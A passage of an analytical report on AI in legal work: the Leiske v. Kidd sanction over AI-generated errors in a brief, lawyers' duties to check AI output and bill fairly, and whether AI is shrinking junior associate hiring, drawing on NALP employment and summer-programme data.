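A 2026 Delaware case involved a subtler error and a more careful firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* gives the most detailed account. *Leiske v. Kidd*, before Delaware's corporate court, the Court of Chancery, was a dispute over the advancement of legal fees, in which one side wants the other to pay its legal costs while a case is still going on. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

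Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, chaired the AI subcommittee at his Wilmington firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. He was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He had used it to help draft and condense the arguments. He assigned a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

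The day after the complaint, he acknowledged the AI use and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the defendants objected, he accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage" and complained that they had not come to him first. His first letter to the court had blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

The matter went to Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who had taken over the case only to decide objections to a magistrate's report (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). She replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" once a lawyer has put fabricated quotations before a court. Brinsa writes that the cited cases were all real, but Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) includes "fictitious citations" in its summary of the problem.

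Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) attributes the fine to his carelessness in not verifying the brief. Will did not sanction the firm, which had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025 and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. Rollo had already accepted full responsibility. Will decided against sending him on an AI ethics course because he had completed several and led the firm's own training. His clients had won the fee dispute in February.

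The junior attorney's role is the part of this case most relevant to Roberts's warning. Rollo used AI for work he might once have given to an associate, then had the associate check it. The associate's and paralegal's checks both failed, but the court still held Rollo responsible because he had signed.

### Who answers for an error

Delaware's rule resembles Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil lawsuits, under which a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has a basis in law. The lawyer can delegate the inquiry but not the certification. A firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Will accepted that the policy and the training made them so.

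Courts have some room to treat a brief's signers differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two and spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility.

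Lawyers also answer to the state bodies that license them. Most states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's model rules, which require partners and other supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and assistants under them comply. A junior associate is responsible even when following orders, but can rely on a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. Whether a case exists is not an arguable question, so an associate who knowingly passes along a fake one would have no such defence.

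In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. It told managers to set clear policies and supervisors to see that people follow them. How much lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read every remaining contract. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities can draw on it.

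The committee's advice on fees follows from the rule that fees must be reasonable. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. If it takes 15 minutes to give the AI the facts for a court paper, the lawyer can bill those 15 minutes plus the time spent reviewing the draft, but not the hours that drafting it by hand would have taken. A lawyer generally can't bill a client for learning to use AI either. If the tool makes a fixed-price job much faster, even the usual fixed price may be unreasonable.

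LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion for accepting that lawyers may use AI, but argues that it "misfires" on fees. One problem is that a lawyer who spends a month learning to work faster can't bill for that month and then has fewer hours to bill. Firms can charge for checking AI's work, however, which is the important detail for beginners.

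Some courts have since written the duty to check into their rules. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", in a passage that UNC Law Library quotes. The requirement covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones, though it can't do much about cases the lawyer never found.

AI is harder to supervise when it does more than answer questions. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) write about agents that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. Meyers runs the law firm Akerman, and Adler runs its AI governance. In 2012 the ABA broadened its rule on non-lawyer "assistants" to cover "assistance", and its comments on the rule included technology-enabled services. Meyers and Adler argue that the rule still does not fit an agent, which has "no license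 to lose or judgment to train". An agent might decide early on that a claim is about breach of contract and never look into fraud. The finished motion may contain no false sentence, so a supervisor has to review that decision as well as the draft.

### Can a beginner judge an AI answer?

The duty to check assumes that lawyers can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often can't when the law is complex or unfamiliar to them. Daniel Schwarcz also worked on both trials with law students, so he is hardly a sceptic about the technology.

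AI can do a great deal of legal work, yet legal practice has changed little. The usual explanations are that professions adopt technology slowly and that rules and institutions hold them back. *Thinking Like A Lawyer In The Age Of Generative AI*, a 2025 draft by Schwarcz and colleagues, adds a cognitive explanation. Lawyers who read an AI answer on unfamiliar law often fail to understand it deeply, which makes it harder to judge the answer's quality, advise the client, adapt the argument to new circumstances or connect one legal issue with another. The problem is worst for junior lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues stress that these difficulties "have nothing to do with" hallucinated sources, so perfect citations would not remove them.

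A junior associate who researches a question by hand reads cases that turn out to be irrelevant and learns why. If a judge asks about one of them, the associate can answer, while someone who received only the finished memo has to work out the answer on the spot. LLRX's *Before Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that supervision takes judgement that lawyers have traditionally built by producing analysis themselves.

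This explanation is plausible, but an essay can't show how large the effect is. Its premise is also weakening. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates said they had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. In the later of the two trials, students gained the most from AI on the more complex tasks, which would be surprising if they couldn't evaluate its answers. But the graders marked the documents and did not question the students, so a student could hand in a good letter without being able to defend it. Schwarcz and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty will fade as lawyers adapt or reflects something basic about legal reasoning.

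One reply is that AI's work is getting easier to check. Newer systems link each claim to a source, so the reader can go directly to the passage. In the later trial, the tool with retrieval added few if any hallucinations. Charlotin regards hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue" that developers can fix to some extent, and his falling counts are consistent with that.

Linking citations to their sources works well against invented cases and partly against misdescribed ones. It doesn't do much for missed authorities or poor strategy, because a model can't link to an argument it left out. Rarer errors can also be harder to find. If a brief cites 40 cases and misdescribes two, a partner who reads five at random has only about a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors.

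Partners accept the risk of mistakes from young lawyers because they get to know each one's habits. After a few months, a partner knows that one associate is careless with dates and another never misses an amendment, and checks their work accordingly. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Stanford HAI that legal AI lacks this kind of "legibility", since little is known about which mistakes the systems make or how likely those mistakes are.

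Ho and his co-authors trace this to the vendors, law firms, academics and public bodies that would have to do the testing, each of which has its own incentives and limits. Where there is enough money, they suggest using a neutral public body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already tests facial recognition. If money is short, they would concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot.

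*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that public benchmarks can't by themselves justify relying on a tool, because the right answer to a legal question can depend on the jurisdiction and the client's goals. A firm could also test the tool on its own past work, where it already knows the answers. That would give it the evidence the ABA committee had in mind when it allowed lighter checking. Models change more often than an associate's habits do, and the firm would have to repeat the test each time the vendor changed the model.

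### Who does the checking

Checking will probably be split among software, junior associates and senior lawyers. Software can confirm that cases exist and flag most that a higher court has overturned. Reading the cited cases is likely to remain junior work for now, since a junior associate's hour costs the client less than a partner's and the firm can bill for it. Beginners can also do this fairly well, because they can compare the draft with the case.

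Senior lawyers should take over looking for missed authorities and bad strategy, because they are better able to notice what is missing. They can't hand over the rest of the checking entirely either, as Rollo found out. A prudent partner would at least reread the authorities that the main argument depends on, so the partner's hours rise while the junior associate's fall.

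## How could faster research change the number of junior jobs?

Faster research means fewer junior jobs unless clients buy much more research or firms find other work for juniors. A firm's response will depend largely on how it makes money from associates.

### What an associate earns for the firm

Associates' salaries are fixed, so a firm earns more from them when it bills more of their hours. Suppose an associate bills 1,900 hours a year at $600 an hour, which is a realistic rate. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, the average lawyer's standard rate in 2025 passed $1,000 at the Am Law 100, the hundred US firms with the highest revenue, and was around $600 at other firms. Those averages include partners, so a junior associate usually charges less than the firm's average.

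At the full rate, the associate's hours for the year are worth $1.14 million. The firm collects less than that, because partners strike out hours that look excessive and clients dispute others. Thomson Reuters puts the share collected for associates at 85.6 per cent, the lowest for any group of lawyers. That leaves about $976,000. If salary, bonus, benefits, office space and support staff cost $500,000 (an invented figure, to keep the sums simple), the firm makes about $476,000 from this associate.

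Partners multiply that profit by employing more associates per partner, and lawyers call this ratio leverage. The profit goes to the equity partners, who own the firm. Many firms also have non-equity partners, who hold the title but own no share of the firm. Miranda (2026), in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, measures leverage in hours and reports that associates worked 1.47 hours for every hour an equity partner worked in the first half of 2026. If every associate and equity partner worked the same number of hours a year, each equity partner in this example would get about $700,000 a year from associates' work, on top of what the partner's own hours brought in.

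Firms also hire beginners because someone has to take over the clients when today's partners retire. If one beginner in ten stays long enough to become a partner, a firm that wants five new partners in ten years has to hire fifty beginners now. It could instead recruit lateral hires, experienced lawyers from other firms, but this is somewhat risky because Thomson Reuters' data suggest that fewer than a third bring all their clients and their whole team with them. Some firm also had to train each lateral hire as a beginner, so firms can't all leave the training to others. This is a reason to keep hiring some beginners even when their hours aren't profitable, though probably not as many as before.

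### The survey that shrinks to $3,100

A junior associate takes 25 hours to do the fifty-state survey by hand, which brings in $15,000 at $600 an hour. With AI, the survey takes 5 hours 10 minutes and brings in $3,100. The firm would need nearly five times as many surveys to fill the same hours.

Raising the hourly rate won't solve this. To earn $15,000 from the shorter job, the firm would have to charge about $2,900 an hour. Thomson Reuters doubts that clients would pay even $2,000 an hour for an associate who can now do ten hours' work in one.

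The firm already fails to collect about 14 per cent of the value of associates' time, so if AI removes exactly those hours, revenue stays the same. Thomson Reuters uses this to explain why firms have kept hiring while they buy AI. But in the survey, 79 per cent of the hours disappear, far more than the firm could lose without reducing its revenue.

Juniors do much else besides surveys, which limits how many jobs faster research could remove. If surveys and similar research fill a fifth of their time and AI removes 79 per cent of that, their total hours fall by about 16 per cent. If nothing else changed, a firm with 100 juniors would then have about 16 more than it needs.

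### How junior jobs could disappear

Clients could refuse to pay for routine hours. Wall Street banks, among the largest buyers of legal work, began openly pressing law firms for lower bills in 2026. Adam Meshel, the global head of legal at Citigroup, told the Financial Times that if AI had reduced the hours on a matter, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". In the same interview, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026), he said Citi now asks firms to bid for work and to explain how much they are saving with AI. Morgan Stanley wants new payment arrangements too. Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings, according to HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. A restructuring partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that the subject is "in almost every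 pitch I see".

It is less clear that clients' bills have shrunk. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, two executives of Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, say that when AI saves time on hourly work, "that savings passes to the client". But the article also reports that big firms raised their rates by more than 10 per cent in a year, which would cancel out a 9 per cent cut in hours. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of in-house lawyers expect their outside firms to become more productive with AI, but only 6 per cent think most of those firms have done so. Most clients had not pushed their firms very hard by January 2026, when Thomson Reuters reported that more than 80 per cent of senior company lawyers weren't requiring outside firms to use AI and that 90 per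 cent of legal spending still went through standard hourly rates.

Partners could also skip the junior and ask AI themselves, which is one reading of the office scene Roberts acted out. That makes sense for a quick question if explaining it to an associate takes fifteen minutes and checking AI's answer takes ten. But for a survey, five hours of checking at a partner's rate of, say, $1,500 an hour would raise the bill from $3,100 to $7,750.

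So far, associates' hours have risen relative to equity partners'. Arvizu (2026), in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, reports that associates' hours rose 4.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while equity partners' hours fell 1.2 per cent. Miranda found that the ratio of associates' hours to equity partners' hours reached a record 1.55 in the last quarter of 2025. The previous peak was 1.44 in 2008, during mass layoffs, whereas firms were hiring in late 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with partners taking over much of the research or checking.

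But these figures combine first-year associates with eighth-years, so experienced associates could be replacing beginners without the figures showing it. LawFuel's *The AI Question BigLaw Doesn’t Want Junior Lawyers Asking* (2026) argues that a fifth-year associate with AI can sometimes produce what used to take two or three juniors several days. This is trade commentary and offers no data, but it fits what the experiments with law students found about speed.

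Companies could keep the work in their own legal departments, and AT&T is the most advanced public example. Its in-house AI unit, LegalEdge, opened in January 2026 and has since taken on nearly all the company's legal research and e-discovery, according to eDiscovery Today's *LegalEdge Gives This Corporate Legal* (2026). On some matters, the unit does 20 to 25 per cent of the work that AT&T used to send almost entirely to law firms and technology vendors. LawFuel reports that the unit has roughly 38 people and that AT&T plans to cut its list of national law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20.

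Some of these jobs would move to the companies. AT&T advertises LegalEdge to law students as a chance to get hands-on experience. But 38 people using AI to do thousands of hours of work that law firms used to do will probably need fewer beginners than the firms did.

Law360's *Clients Are Driving The AI Revolution In Law Firms* cites a survey in which 65 per cent of in-house professionals expected wider use of generative AI to lower their spending on outside firms. Some law firms are helping clients cut that spending. Cleary Gottlieb, an Am Law 100 firm, still bills by the hour, but its subsidiary ClearyX offers clients tools to do some of the work themselves (Karabin, 2026, *Am Law 100 firm’s unique approach to AI legal services revolution*).

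Finally, firms could spend the money on software and engineers. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Cooley, a Palo Alto firm with many technology clients, has created a subsidiary called Cooley AI. The subsidiary was recruiting for 14 technology jobs in September 2026, according to the same report. Covington & Burling, Cravath, Kirkland & Ellis, and Latham & Watkins are also competing for technologists.

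In June, Cooley (2026) announced an AI workspace for startups, built with the legal AI company Legora and offered first to companies in the startup programme Y Combinator. Semafor's *New Cooley platform provides AI legal help for startups* (2026) describes it as a way for startups to make legal decisions without a lawyer. For example, it can analyse a nondisclosure agreement, which is typical work for a junior associate. Many young startups wouldn't have paid Cooley's rates for that, so the workspace may replace fewer associate hours than it seems. It could also bring in clients who need a lawyer later.

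Until recently, firms spent too little on AI for it to crowd out salaries. Bloomberg Government's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay* cites a Citi survey in which firms spent 0.11 per cent of their revenue on generative AI. For a firm with revenue of $1 billion, that is $1.1 million, or about two associates at the hypothetical cost above. An executive at one large firm expected AI costs to rise in 2026 and 2027, and they probably have. Arvizu reports that spending on technology and knowledge management (the staff and systems that organise a firm's know-how) was 11.6 per cent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

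Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) concludes that firms "haven't traded headcount for hardware" and have increased both. The Am Law 100 spent less on recruitment and added lawyers more slowly, while the next hundred firms spent more on recruitment. If engineers are displacing junior lawyers anywhere, it is most likely at the top of the market, where AI budgets are also growing fastest.

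### How juniors could stay busy

The most hopeful argument is that cheaper legal work will lead clients to buy more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Suppose the lender used to order its repossession survey once a year. At $3,100 each, it might order one every quarter, for $12,400 a year. The juniors' hours would still fall, from 25 a year to just under 21. If the lender ordered a survey every month, the hours would rise to 62.

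If the hourly rate stays the same, faster research will reduce junior hours on a kind of work unless clients spend at least as much on it in total as they did before it became cheaper. That condition is hard to meet for fifty-state surveys, which few clients need every month. It is more plausible for lawsuits that people now abandon because the research would cost more than they could win. But many of those people would go to small firms, so the largest firms could hire fewer junior lawyers even if the profession as a whole grew.

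Total hours at the average firm rose 1.9 per cent in 2025 and 2.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, well above the average of 0.6 per cent since 2010, according to Thomson Reuters. The company had forecast that hours would be shrinking by the middle of 2026, but Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports that the year was by then on course to be the strongest since 2021. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in good news about those tools, but a Citi survey of more than 200 firms also found growth of 1.9 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025).

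These totals already exclude any time that AI saved, so firms must have found enough other work to more than replace it. That is good news for associates, but it doesn't show that AI raised demand by making legal work cheaper, because firms in Citi's survey raised their rates by 9.6 per cent over the same nine months. Thomson Reuters attributes most of the growth to tariffs, new regulations and political upheaval, which could subside.

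Clients do respond to price, though. In the second half of 2025, hours grew by nearly 5 per cent at midsize firms but by less than 2 per cent at the Am Law 100, as companies moved work to firms that often charged 40 per cent less. This shift meant that clients paid less per hour on average in 2025 than in 2024 despite higher rates, and Thomson Reuters thinks this may be how most of them could afford the extra work. By early 2026, hours were no longer growing faster at midsize firms. AI also creates legal work directly. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) credits AI-related work and higher rates for the strong start to the year.

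Checking AI's work protects some junior jobs even if demand stays flat. But in the survey it keeps only about a fifth of the original hours, so it can reduce the job losses but not prevent them. It would protect more jobs if courts or clients insisted on stricter review, and fewer as AI makes fewer mistakes. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) reports that Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that AI is raising billable hours. If so, checking may be one reason, along with the extra work firms can take on.

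Fixed fees would let firms keep what AI saves. Suppose the firm charges $10,000 for the survey however long it takes. An associate who costs $500,000 a year costs about $263 an hour, so doing the survey manually costs the firm about $6,600 and leaves a profit of $3,400. With AI, the cost falls to about $1,400 and the profit rises to $8,600. The client also pays a third less than the $15,000 it used to pay.

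A fixed fee protects the firm's income but not necessarily the associate's job. The firm profits from every hour of work it removes, whereas it would lose money if it billed by the hour. Fixed fees would therefore save jobs only if the firm used its higher profit to lower prices and win more work, or to give beginners more training. The kind of competitive bidding Citi and Morgan Stanley want would push the $10,000 fee down in any case. Because nine-tenths of spending is still billed by the hour, fixed fees can't yet explain much about hiring.

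Juniors could also move on to harder work sooner, such as drafting the argument that the research supports. Thomson Reuters believes this is already happening, with AI taking over hours that firms weren't getting paid for and associates spending more time on valuable tasks. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that hours per lawyer fell 0.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 while fees per lawyer kept growing. That is consistent with lawyers doing more valuable work, but steep rate increases would produce the same result. The amount of harder work is also limited. If first-year associates start drafting motions, the third-year associates who used to draft them will need other work, and they may be the ones who run short.

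### What each route predicts

Several of these changes can happen at once, but they would leave different traces in firms' hiring and accounts.

| Route | Hiring of beginners | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Clients refuse to pay for routine hours | Falls, first at firms with the most demanding clients | Firms collect a smaller share of juniors' time |
| Partners ask AI themselves | Falls | Equity partners' hours rise relative to associates' |
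| Companies keep the work | Falls at law firms, rises somewhat in legal departments | Firms lose routine matters but keep complex ones |
| Firms buy software and engineers instead | Falls even as revenue grows | Technology budgets grow faster than lawyers' pay |
| Cheaper work raises demand | Holds steady or rises | Prices per job fall, but total hours rise |
| Juniors check AI's output | Falls, but by less than research time does | Juniors bill more time for review |
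| Fixed fees let firms keep savings | Holds steady only if firms use the savings to win work or train | Hours per job fall while profits rise |
| Juniors do harder work sooner | Holds steady, perhaps with fewer mid-level jobs | Firms collect a larger share of juniors' time |

Total hours and the number of lawyers are poor guides to beginners' prospects, because a firm can increase both by hiring experienced lawyers from other firms. Any change should show up first in summer programmes, which large firms fill at least a year before the permanent jobs begin. Hours and revenue were both growing in 2025 and 2026, so a drop in beginner hiring in those years would be harder than usual to attribute to a lack of work.

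## Are fewer new lawyers being hired?

Yes, employers hired about 2,700 fewer people from the law school class of 2025 than from the class of 2024, but the class was also about 2,700 people smaller, so a graduate's chance of finding a job hardly changed. That chance will probably fall, because much larger classes are coming and big firms have been shrinking the summer programmes through which they hire.

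### How NALP counts jobs

The fullest figures come from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), whose roughly 3,000 members advise students, lawyers and firms on legal careers. NALP records what graduates are doing about ten months after a May graduation. For the class of 2025, it recorded their status as of 16 March 2026, with data covering more than 97 per cent of graduates from accredited law schools, according to NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026).

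The employment rate is the share of graduates with a job among those whose status NALP knows. NALP's *Class of 2025 National Summary Report* lists 36,206 graduates, of whom 35,139 had a known status and 32,619 had a job. Any job counts, even part-time work outside law. The share in bar-admission jobs, which require or are likely to require a licence to practise law, is a better guide to the market for lawyers.

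Recent classes have beaten older classes' employment records, but they also had longer to find work before NALP checked on them. NALP checked six months after graduation until the mid-1990s, then at nine months, and at ten months starting with the class of 2014.

### A strong year with fewer jobs

Nikia Gray, who runs NALP, and Danielle Taylor, its research director, report in *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026) that 92.8 per cent of the class had jobs, second only to the 93.4 per cent of the class of 2024. A record 84.6 per cent had jobs requiring bar admission, compared with 64.4 per cent for the classes of 2012 and 2013, which graduated in the aftermath of the financial crisis. Separate data from the American Bar Association put the share in jobs requiring a licence at 83 per cent, up one point and also a record, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Graduate Employment Hits Record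 High Again in 2025, ABA Data Shows* (2026).

Most of these were good jobs. About 98 per cent were full-time, and only 6.7 per cent of employed graduates were looking for a different job, down from 24.6 per cent in the class of 2011. Law schools sometimes improve their numbers by paying for graduates' jobs, but they funded only 486 this time. Without those, the employment rate would still have been about 91 per cent.

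The number of jobs, however, fell by 7.7 per cent, from 35,335 to 32,619, while the class shrank by 7.0 per cent. Jobs requiring bar admission also fell, even though their share set a record. The published rates imply that the class of 2025 held roughly 2,150 fewer of these jobs than the class before it, a fall of about 7 per cent.

| Employer | Jobs, class of 2025 | Change from class of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
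| Law firms | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Government | 3,908 | −14.6% |
| Judges (clerkships) | 3,253 | −8.3% |
| Public interest (legal aid, public defenders, non-profits) | 2,945 | −13.9% |
| Business | 2,180 | −11.9% |
| Education | 445 | −8.1% |
| All, including a few unknown | 32,619 | −7.7% |

Law firms hired over 940 fewer graduates, the largest drop in number but the smallest in percentage. The graduating class shrank by a larger percentage, so the share of graduates who went to law firms rose from 53 to 55 per cent. Nearly all of those whose position NALP knows joined as associates.

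Public employers cut hiring much more sharply. The federal government, which froze hiring in January 2025, hired 692 graduates outside the courts, down from 1,099. ABA Journal's *Fewer law school grads head to government, public interest or clerkship jobs* reports bar association data showing a fall of about 14 per cent across these sectors.

The figures for business don't show companies hiring the new lawyers whom law firms turn away. The share of graduates who took jobs in business was the smallest since the class of 1989, and just over 500 of those jobs, fewer than a quarter, were for lawyers in companies' legal departments. AT&T's in-house unit may be an early example of a trend, but national hiring figures don't show one yet.

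### The largest firms

Firms of more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, about 540 (7.5 per cent) fewer than the year before. This was their first drop since the class of 2014, but they still hired two-thirds more graduates than the roughly 3,950 they took from that class.

The largest firms have become the main employer of new lawyers. In the early 2010s, firms of ten or fewer lawyers hired more than twice as many graduates, but the largest firms moved ahead with the class of 2021 and now hire more than one in five graduates who find work. Their decisions therefore matter more to a typical student than they used to. Unlike the largest firms, firms with 101 to 250 lawyers hired seven more graduates than the year before, their highest total since the class of 2008.

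Mergers distort these figures slightly. When two firms of 300 lawyers merge, their new recruits move into the top category even though the firms haven't hired anyone extra. Many firms merged in this period, so hiring at firms that were already very large may have fallen by somewhat more than 7.5 per cent.

Starting salaries show no sign of a hiring slump. The median for the whole class rose 5.3 per cent to a record $100,000. At the largest firms the median was $225,000, and some of those firms raised starting pay to $235,000 in June 2026. A firm that expected to stop hiring beginners would have little reason to raise their pay, although one that wanted fewer of them might pay more to get its first choices.

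The median salary at law firms as a whole fell by 3.1 per cent to $155,000, mainly because the largest firms, which pay the most, accounted for a smaller share of the jobs. Salaries held steady or rose in nearly every size of firm, including a 5 per cent rise to $84,000 at firms of ten or fewer.

The mean reported salary of $128,412 is a poor guide to what any one graduate earns, because relatively few salaries were near it. Half of the reported salaries were between $60,000 and $100,000, and more than a fifth were around $225,000. Gray and Taylor estimate that the mean is also about 5.5 per cent too high, because NALP has salaries for most jobs at the largest firms but only about half of those at the smallest.

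### Why the rate and the count disagree

If the class of 2025 had been as large as the class of 2024, with 38,937 graduates, but had found the same 32,619 jobs, its employment rate would have been roughly 86 per cent, nearly seven points below the actual rate. This assumes that NALP would have known the status of the same proportion of graduates (97 per cent), so the calculation divides 32,619 by about 37,800. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the main entrance exam for law schools, gives no figure but also says a larger class would have had "considerably weaker" results.

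The 86 per cent is a calculation, not a forecast, and it assumes that the number of jobs would have stayed at 32,619. With another 2,700 graduates looking for work, some employers would have filled posts that stayed empty, so the total would have been higher. NALP counts the jobs that graduates hold, not vacancies, so its figures do not show how much higher.

If the class of 2025 had matched the record employment rate of 93.4 per cent, it would have held about 32,820 jobs, only 200 more than it actually held and still some 2,500 fewer than the class of 2024. More than nine-tenths of the fall in jobs would therefore have occurred even if graduates' chances of finding work had not worsened.

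So the rate doesn't show any drop in demand for beginners, and the count exaggerates it. Measuring demand requires looking at employers that get more good applicants than they can take, since they decide for themselves how many to hire. The federal government was one, and it withdrew offers that students had already accepted. The largest law firms are another, so their 7.5 per cent cut is better evidence of weaker demand than the 7.7 per cent fall in all jobs.

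### Smaller summer classes

Most large firms hire almost all their new lawyers through programmes for students between their second and third years of law school, as LSAC's *2025 1L Class* explains. About 96 to 98 per cent of participants get an offer to return.

Law firms' summer classes have been getting smaller. The average office had ten second-year students in the summers of 2022 and 2023, nine in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). The 2025 average was the lowest since 2020, when many firms cancelled or cut back their programmes because of the pandemic. Classes in New York offices were larger, averaging 29.

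Firms still made offers to 97 per cent of their summer students in 2025, the same as in 2024. They cut hiring by offering fewer summer places, so the cuts affected applicants who didn't get one.

These averages are rounded and depend on which offices answer the survey. Above the Law's *Biglaw Summer Associate Recruiting Leaves OCI in the Dust* (2025), which covered NALP's previous report, gave an average of 12, not nine, for the summer of 2024. The two series shouldn't be mixed, but both fell in 2024.

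Other measures for 2025 point the same way. James Leipold, who ran NALP for more than 18 years and now advises LSAC, wrote that the largest firms' summer classes were their smallest since 2012. He also reported in *NALP* that the total number of students who took part and received offers was the lowest since 2021.

The students of summer 2024 became the class of 2025, so the drop in the average from ten to nine came before the largest firms' 7.5 per cent cut. The drop from nine to eight should show up in the class of 2026, for which Gray and Taylor expect another decline. If hiring at the largest firms fell in the same proportion, they would take about 5,900 graduates from that class. But the averages are so heavily rounded that the true change could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a fifth.

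### Summer 2026 and after

The decline may have stopped in 2025, when firms recruiting for the summer of 2026 made 0.4 per cent more offers in total than a year earlier. The median office made only four offers, a record low, so a few big offices must have made more while many others made fewer.

The acceptance rate also rose by three percentage points, to a record 52 per cent. Together with the slight rise in offers, that implies about 6 per cent more acceptances. One Los Angeles firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, described its 2026 summer programme as its largest ever, according to Law360 Pulse's *Munger Tolles To Expand Summer Associate Revamp In 2027*.

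Firms remained choosy, however. In 2025, 47 per cent of students who reached a final round of interviews got an offer, compared with 50 to 58 per cent between 2014 and 2022. NALP plans a further survey in the autumn on how many of the 2026 summer students received offers to return, according to its *2026 Survey of Legal Employers on Summer Program Recruiting* (2026).

Offers for summer 2027 are harder to interpret because firms made them so early. *Big Law Student Recruiting Mid-March Insights* (2026), by the recruiting software company Flo Recruit, reports that 665 per cent more candidates reached the offer stage in January 2026 than in January 2025. The increase reflects earlier offers, not a hiring boom. Firms had already moved most offers to before July in 2025, and in 2026 they moved many to the middle of students' first year. By mid-March the activity was tailing off.

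NALP announced its newest recruiting findings on 1 December 2026 under a headline about a "race for talent" that starts in the first year. NALP says some firms now offer a student two summers at once or pay a bonus for committing early. Firms evidently still compete hard for the students they want most, but they can do that while hiring fewer people overall, so the findings offer little reassurance to a student with average grades.

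Students who miss out on a summer place have few other ways into a large firm. Only 22 per cent of offices recruited third-year students in 2025, a share NALP (2026) considers normal, and some of those offices were hiring students who had lost federal job offers. Many firms prefer to hire experienced lawyers. According to SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026), lateral hires made up 51 per cent of the associates recruited by the 200 highest-earning firms in 2025, and 62 per cent of those recruited by midsize firms.

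### The larger classes to come

Law school takes three years, so the effect of rising applications on the job market is slow but easy to date.

| Class | Started law school | Second-year summer | Size of class | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2021 | 2023 | 38,937 graduates | Ten students per office |
| 2025 | 2022 | 2024 | 36,206 graduates | Nine students per office |
| 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | Smallest intake since 2017 | Eight students per office |
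| 2027 | 2024 | 2026 | Considerably larger | Total offers up 0.4% |
| 2028 | 2025 | 2027 | Largest intake in 13 years | Many offers by early 2026 |
| 2029 | 2026 | 2028 | Applicants up 9% | Recruiting still to come |

The class of 2026 may do well for the same reason as the class of 2025, its small size. Its employment rate could stay high even if the largest firms hire fewer of its members. A high rate when NALP publishes the figures in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that demand for new lawyers had recovered.

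The class of 2027 will be a better test. If firms hire only as many people as they did from the class of 2025, the employment rate will fall because more graduates will be competing. Leipold expects larger classes and weaker demand from firms to lower employment "in a measurable way", and Gray and Taylor name 2027 and 2028 as the difficult years. Gray advises law schools to stop expanding until the longer trend is clearer.

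Applicants don't seem to have been put off. SurePoint, which sells software to law firms, cites LSAC figures showing 9 per cent more applicants in 2026 than in 2025, and 27 per cent more than the average of the previous four years. Leipold thinks the record employment results of recent classes are part of the attraction. If so, students are choosing law school partly because of results that will be several years old when they graduate.

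Law schools can reject applicants, so more applicants don't necessarily mean more lawyers. Students who started in the autumn of 2026 will graduate in 2029, and NALP will count their jobs in March 2030. According to Genova's account of what Roberts said at Rice, the hard period would begin around then.

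## How much of the fall in hiring is due to AI?

AI probably caused very little of the fall in hiring from the class of 2025, because large firms chose most of their recruits from that class in 2023, when AI was much worse at legal work. It may play a larger part in the cuts firms are making now, but the available data can't show how large.

### What firms could know in 2023

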